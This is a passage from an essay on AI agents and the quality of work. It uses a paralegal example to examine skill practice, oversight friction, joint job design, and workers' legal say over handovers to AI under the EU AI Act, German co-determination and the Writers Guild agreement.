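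An employer that does pay for practice may choose a kind that people dislike. Suppose the paralegal drafts a brief every Friday, and the firm deletes it because the agent's version went to the court on Thursday. She uses her skill, but the brief helps nobody. By Hackman and Oldham's criteria, the exercise has variety and perhaps autonomy but almost no significance. She may well start to see it as one of the pointless tasks that people want to hand over to AI.

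Practice can feel worthwhile even if nobody uses the result, because the person may need the skill later. Musicians who play scales expect to perform, and pilots who train in simulators may one day have to land a damaged aircraft. The paralegal's Friday brief makes more sense to her if she sometimes drafts for real than if she never will. Workers have nothing to stay ready for if AI never fails, and *Managing the Human Fallback* finds that a firm may have most reason to involve its workers when AI is moderately reliable.

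It would be better for the paralegal to draft real briefs and have the agent look for weak points. Her practice would then help a client, and the firm would still benefit from the agent. But by the earlier figures, this would take an extra hour and a half per document, plus the time she needs to consider the agent's comments. A firm could limit the extra time by doing this only for briefs that are not urgent, or for the kind of case where she and the agent together do better than the agent alone.

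### What friction costs the people it is meant to protect

Designers call it friction when a system deliberately makes people stop and think. If the paralegal checks 44 documents a week and must spend five minutes typing a reason for each approval, the typing takes her three hours and 40 minutes. She would probably start pasting the same sentence into every box. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who get too many requests may approve them by habit, and suggests adding friction only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. If she had to type a reason for only one document in ten, she would spend about 22 minutes a week on it. But the system would have to detect when it was uncertain, and the same paper notes that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

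Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Ranjit and colleagues found that workers often saw the stricter designs that developers favoured as needless friction. Some of this dislike may fade once people notice the benefit, as a dislike of exercise can. But having to justify every decision to a machine also reduces people's autonomy, so a firm that tries to protect workers' skills this way could make their jobs worse.

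Letting people choose in advance which work to do without the agent might avoid some of this. The paralegal could decide on Monday which two briefs she will draft herself that week, before she is short of time and tempted to open the agent's version. This would leave people more freedom than compulsory pauses and be harder to skip than an optional delay, but no experiment described here has tested it.

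To check whether the friction works, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews and how often they disagree with the agent. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. Employees who knew about the tracking might leave documents open for longer without reading them.

### Competing with firms that skip the practice

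The junior paralegal's training took 12.75 hours a week, or about $380 at $30 an hour. A rival firm could save that money by having its own junior paralegal only check its agent's work. It could then charge clients less, at least until the agent failed or the firm ran out of people who could judge a brief.

Better recruitment may make up for some of this. *Managing the Human Fallback* models two firms that can't compete on pay, so they compete through the skills their jobs build. If workers care strongly about learning, a firm that keeps them involved attracts better people. If workers care only weakly, firms invest less than a firm that didn't have to compete for workers. Two firms that start identical may also diverge, with one building skill while the other hires workers the first has trained. The model covers competition for staff and does not show that clients will pay more for what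 the staff have learned, so a firm that is good to work for may still struggle.

When a firm competes this way, it may favour people who are already skilled. In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave invests most in the least skilled, because they can improve the most as a backup for when AI fails. Once workers can leave, the firm may invest most in the more skilled, because the chance to gain skill attracts them more than it attracts the less skilled. A senior paralegal could then get the interesting briefs instead of a junior one.

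Rules that apply to every competitor would remove the advantage of skipping practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes compulsory checks for some kinds of task, so that agents can't win business by leaving them out. Regulators similarly require pilots and reactor operators to practise, but they introduced those rules to prevent accidents. A practice rule for legal drafting would be harder to justify, and it might secure very little valued work. If every paralegal had to draft five affidavits a quarter, a firm could comply with about ten hours of each paralegal's time and use the other 500 for checking the agent's drafts.

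## Job design and workers' say over what is handed over

An agent can leave someone with a poor job however many safeguards its designers build in. Suppose the law firm's agent lets people choose a brief's argument before it starts writing. If the firm has one senior lawyer choose every argument and gives the paralegal the proofreading, the feature doesn't help the paralegal. Managers decide who does what, so better agents help only if managers also consider which tasks each person is left with.

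### Designing the job and the agent together

The main principle of the socio-technical approach is joint optimisation, which means that an organisation should design its technology and its jobs together, so that they work well in combination. Organisations usually buy the best machine and then find people to do the rest. The approach grew out of studies of British coal mines, where the same machinery supported two very different ways of dividing the work.

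Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, argue that public debate focuses on retraining people to fit new technology and neglects changing the technology and the jobs to fit people. They cite research suggesting that managers and other professionals don't naturally create varied, autonomous jobs, so firms could easily repeat the mistake Bainbridge described and leave people with only the monitoring.

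When one hospital introduced a surgical robot, the scrub nurses at first only prepared the instrument tables and cleaned up afterwards, and they felt they no longer had a role. One day a trainee surgeon, frustrated at not working at the console, asked a senior nurse to take over as assistant at the patient's side. The nurse became very good at it and pushed for nurses to take on more. Although the robot hadn't changed, the nurses ended up with a larger role than they had before it arrived, and the trainee could sit beside the surgeon and learn. The improvement came about almost by accident, and a hospital can't count on that happening.

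Parker and Grote recommend that firms plan jobs and technology together, that developers and buyers consider people's needs from the start, and that governments support both through policy. They also recommend teaching work design to managers, engineers and employees. They accept the criticism that earlier socio-technical projects often rearranged jobs around a machine that nobody was willing to change. They describe the success of formal methods for this kind of design as "mixed at best", so following one does not guarantee good jobs.

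The approach does give a firm a definite goal. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, explains that a well-designed task is complete, meaning it includes preparation, planning, execution and control. Suppose two paralegals handle 20 cases with the help of an agent. The firm could have one meet all the clients and the other check all the drafts, or it could give each of them ten cases to see through from the first meeting to the final filing. The agent might do the same work in both arrangements, but in the second neither paralegal would spend the whole week checking drafts.

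### Planning handovers as a bundle

The law firm could apply this by listing the paralegal's tasks and asking her to rate how much she values each one and how much it teaches her. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that checking the agent's work on a task takes a quarter as long as doing the task.

| Task | Hours per week | Valued (1 to 5) | Teaches (1 to 5) | Hours saved by a handover |
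|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendars and filing | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Summarising records | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Legal research | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Drafting | 12 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Meeting clients | 4 | 4 | 3 | None |

Suppose the firm wants to free 12 hours a week. If it picks tasks one at a time, starting with the largest saving, it hands over drafting first, which saves 9 hours. To reach 12, it then hands over the calendars and filing as well, and the paralegal keeps only 12 of her 24 valued hours. If the firm instead chooses all the tasks together, it can hand over the calendars, filing and records, which saves exactly 12 hours and lets her keep all 24 valued hours.

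The method can't remove every conflict. If the firm wants to save 20 hours, it has to hand over almost 11 hours of research or drafting, even after giving the agent all the filing and records. Letting her keep the drafting can also take more time than the table suggests, because an agent that does several steps in a row needs less checking. Still, the firm would know what it was taking from her before it decided.

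The plan should also cover what she will do with the 12 hours. If the firm fills them with checking, she has gained nothing from giving up the filing. The firm may also want to keep some of the record summaries for a trainee, who would learn more from writing them than their low rating for enjoyment suggests.

A team has to collect its own ratings of tasks, because people who do the same job disagree widely about which ones they like. That disagreement can make it easier to divide the work that remains. If only 24 hours of drafting remain for four paralegals, the two who love it could take 12 each while the other two take more of the client meetings. Workers would rate tasks more honestly if the firm first promised that nobody would lose their job because of the ratings.

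Workers also need to try an agent before they can judge what it will do to their jobs. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, a talk on AI and works councils, Kuttner (2026) proposes that the law require employers to introduce AI in stages, with a demonstration, a proof of concept and a pilot before a full roll-out. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* describes tools that employee representatives could use during these stages, including checklists and a moderated discussion of what the system should do. It also distinguishes technology that assists people from technology to which they delegate, which is close to asking whether work is being handed over.

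After the roll-out, the firm could review the job every six months by repeating the ratings, counting the hours spent checking, and having the paralegal draft a brief unaided. The ratings may change, because a task can matter more to her once she has lost others. Each handover could also lapse at the review unless the firm renews it. An unaided test every six months would probably have exposed the loss of skill at AccComp years earlier.

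The review has to look at what people actually do because, as Herrmann points out, management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. A paralegal with a deadline may ask the agent to write the brief that the plan reserved for her, and after a few deadlines this may be her normal way of working.

### Whether having a say changes the outcome

The evidence is better for giving people control over their daily work than for formal consultation. Parker and Grote cite a 1990 study of advanced manufacturing machines by Wall and colleagues, which compared letting operators handle problems themselves to having them monitor the machine and leave problems to specialists. When operators had control, the machines performed better and the operators had higher wellbeing, especially where the process was unpredictable. AI agents still fail often enough that a similar arrangement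 might work with them. For instance, a paralegal could rewrite an agent's instructions instead of reporting its mistakes to the IT department. The advantage may shrink as agents become more reliable.

Parker and Grote also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2016), in which people used an algorithm to make forecasts. Those who could modify it trusted it more, performed better and were more satisfied. However, they had a say only in how to use the algorithm, not in whether to have it.

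*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) comes closer to testing formal representation. A 1991 Finnish law gave employees of companies with at least 150 workers a right to representatives on the board. The researchers compared how jobs changed in companies above and below that size. They found at most small improvements in job quality and no effect on how often people quit. A later extension of shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects. Representation did not harm the companies, and their productivity rose slightly. The representatives dealt with many matters besides technology and could not outvote the owners, so the study doesn't show what a stronger right over handovers would do. It is still a reason to doubt that representation alone would keep much work such as drafting in employees' hands.

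Employees in Germany have unusually strong rights, but evidence from there is more limited than one might expect. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* reports that companies with co-determination do better at digitalisation. The foundation belongs to the union federation DGB. Companies with strong employee representation also tend to be large and well established, which could explain the difference. Even when digitalisation succeeds, it may not improve employees' work.

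At the metalworkers' union IG Metall, which employs about 2,500 people, staff tried out AI together before agreeing on binding rules. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, the rules are meant to allow more use of AI in general and to rule it out completely in some cases. A union has better reasons than most employers to consult its staff, so this one case shows little more than that such an agreement is possible. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) describes reliable studies of how AI affects workers and the quality of their work as rare.

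### What the existing rules protect

The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before starting to use a high-risk AI system at work. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring staff, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's post *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027.

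Even then, the duty will do little for the content of work. The law firm Freshfields notes that it doesn't extend to lower-risk systems, and that it isn't entirely clear whether the Act creates a separate obligation. An agent that only drafts briefs would normally not count as high-risk, so a junior paralegal's employer might not have to tell her that it was taking over her drafting. Her employer might have to tell her about a system meant to preserve her skills by giving her the briefs she needed to learn from, because that system would allocate tasks according to her past performance.

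German law goes much further. Employees can elect a works council, and the Works Constitution Act gives it rights of different strengths. The employer must inform the council about plans to use AI and consult it about their effects, "taking particular account of" the nature of people's work, in the English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice. This duty directly covers the content of work, but the employer can still go ahead after consulting the council.

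The council has a stronger right, called co-determination, over technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and over health protection. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The law firm Covington warns in its guide for employers, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), that a council can also ask a court to stop a roll-out until the employer has followed the procedure. The firm rates the risk to employers from both of these rights as high.

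Some other provisions look promising for valued work but turn out to be narrow:

- The council can demand a remedy when changes to jobs place a special burden on employees and obviously contradict established findings about designing work for people. Covington rates the risk to employers from this right as low.
- The council has a say over training when a change leaves employees without enough skill for their work. A paralegal who has lost her drafting has the opposite problem, since she now has more skill than her job requires.
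- The council must consent to a transfer to another work area in companies with more than 20 employees. It could argue that a job without drafting is a different work area, but the employer could reply that operational reasons justify the change.
- The council can call in an expert whenever it has to assess AI, which helps it understand a system but doesn't give it more power over the result.

A works council's right to co-determine monitoring may give it some influence over other decisions. The employers' association Südwesttextil explains in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that co-determination applies to any AI system that could monitor staff, even if only in theory, which includes most of the systems that firms introduce. A council could agree more readily to logs of an agent's activity if the firm left some drafting to employees. But this influence is fragile. A Hamburg court found no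 right of co-determination where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts, and a council whose only leverage is monitoring may prefer to use it to protect jobs.

These rights may soon change. Covington reports that Germany's governing coalition wants to make introducing AI easier and faster while respecting co-determination, and expects employers and unions to develop proposals. Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports that employers think much of the process is too slow and some rights go too far. IG Metall wants stronger works councils, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that by December the union and employer federations had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination.

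The best-known protection in the United States is a contract with terms on AI, which the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, negotiated after its 2023 strike. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, companies can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material they provide. They also can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, because the contract treats the writer as the first author.

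If a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $60,000 (invented figures), a company without this rule could save $40,000 by generating the draft and hiring a writer to fix it. With the rule, it pays the writer $100,000 either way, so it has much less reason to hand the draft to AI. This comes close to making the employer pay for what the worker loses, which firms otherwise have little reason to do. But a company that wants to save time can still generate the draft, and the writer would then receive the full fee and credit for work that feels like a rewrite.

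WGA members approved a successor agreement in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, and it runs until May 2030 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 terms and requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train commercial AI systems. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers (WGA, 2026). The new requirement concerns pay for past scripts and doesn't affect who writes future ones.

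| Rule | What it mainly protects | Workers' say over which tasks go to AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duty to inform | Knowledge of high-risk systems | None |
| German co-determination | Privacy and health | Indirect, through bargaining |
| German consultation on AI and job design | The content of work | A hearing, but no power to refuse |
| Writers Guild agreement | Pay and credit | Writers can refuse to use AI themselves |

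### The case against a worker veto

None of these rules lets workers veto a handover on the grounds that they would miss the work. Employers would mainly object that such a right causes delay, since even the existing German procedures can hold up a project substantially. Suppose an agent would save a firm $200 a month for each of 100 employees. Six months of negotiation would cost the firm $120,000 in lost savings. If each employee would have given up $300 a month to keep the task, the delay spares them a loss worth $180,000, so it does more good than harm. If the task is worth only $150 a month to each of them, the delay spares them $90,000, and the firm and its employees together would have been better off without it.

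Strong co-determination rights don't seem to have stopped German employers from adopting AI. The share of workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to almost 25% in 2025, according to the research institute IAB (2026). Adoption might have been faster without these rights, though, and most of the adopters used common, freely available tools, which are much easier to introduce than an agent that takes over a workflow.

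A veto could also protect the people who already have the good work at the expense of everyone else. In a firm with six senior paralegals, two trainees and 60 hours of drafting left each week, the seniors could outvote the trainees, take ten hours each and leave the trainees the checking. People who haven't been hired yet would have no vote. A firm could reduce this problem by reserving some of the tasks that teach the most for trainees, and German law already provides for a separate trainee delegation. Removing workers' say wouldn't make the outcome fair either. Parker and Grote note that highly skilled workers tend to get more of the freedom that technology offers because they have more bargaining power.

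The most serious objection is that customers may need the agent. A doctor who enjoys reading scans shouldn't be able to block a system that finds more tumours. Parker and Grote also describe an experiment by Itoh and Inagaki in which a design that didn't let people intervene was safer than two that gave them the final say. A sensible right would therefore exclude cases where keeping the task with a person makes the service clearly worse or more dangerous. Someone independent would have to judge which cases qualify, because a firm can describe almost any saving as a benefit to its customers.

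These objections are much weaker against rights that stop short of a veto. Under co-determination, neither the employer nor the works council can block the other for ever, because the conciliation committee decides. A firm could adopt the same arrangement for handovers, with a deadline to keep talks from dragging on. It could also compensate workers for the work they lose. Kuttner proposes that employers spend a fixed share of their productivity gains on training and on time for it. If the share were a quarter, the paralegal whose handovers saved 12 hours a week would get three of those hours to learn something new.

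A veto would also fail to stop many handovers, because workers often hand over tasks themselves. Anthropic's engineers chose to give Claude more of their work, one task at a time, and a vote on whether to introduce Claude wouldn't have changed that. Someone who wants to keep a skill may need protection from deadline pressure as well as from her manager's decisions.

### Changing which AI gets built

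Workers can only choose among the agents that exist, and developers have good reason to build agents that replace labour, because customers can easily calculate what they will save in wages and will pay for that. Customers find it much harder to put a price on a tool that makes a paralegal's job more skilled.

In 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed ways to encourage what they call pro-worker AI, which makes workers' expertise more valuable or creates new expert tasks for them. They wanted the US government to narrow the gap between taxes on employing people and taxes on buying equipment or software, fund research on technology that complements workers, and build its own expertise on AI, partly to advise on which systems public schools and hospitals should adopt.

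Taxes can determine whether a firm uses a worker or an agent when their costs are close. Suppose having the paralegal draft costs the firm $1,000 a month, including $200 in taxes on her employment, and an agent would cost $900 with almost no tax. The firm chooses the agent, but it would keep the paralegal if both were taxed equally. If the price of the agent falls to $50, no plausible change in the tax on her wages will alter the firm's choice. Equalising taxes therefore has less effect as agents get cheaper, while research funding and public purchasing could still influence what people can buy.

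Autor has since argued that AI could help people with less formal training do some of the work now reserved for doctors and lawyers. For example, an agent might support a paralegal advising tenants in simple disputes. Many places allow only lawyers to give legal advice, so governments might have to change professional licensing as well as taxes. Lawyers who enjoy these disputes would have reason to object.

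Creating expert tasks is also a different aim from protecting valued ones. The paralegal might earn more by advising tenants and still wish she were drafting. Measuring success by wages would miss this, so a programme meant to protect valued work would have to ask people which tasks they want as well as what they earn. Korinek and Stiglitz find that policy should put more weight on wellbeing as labour loses economic value, which suggests that workers' preferences about tasks will become more important.
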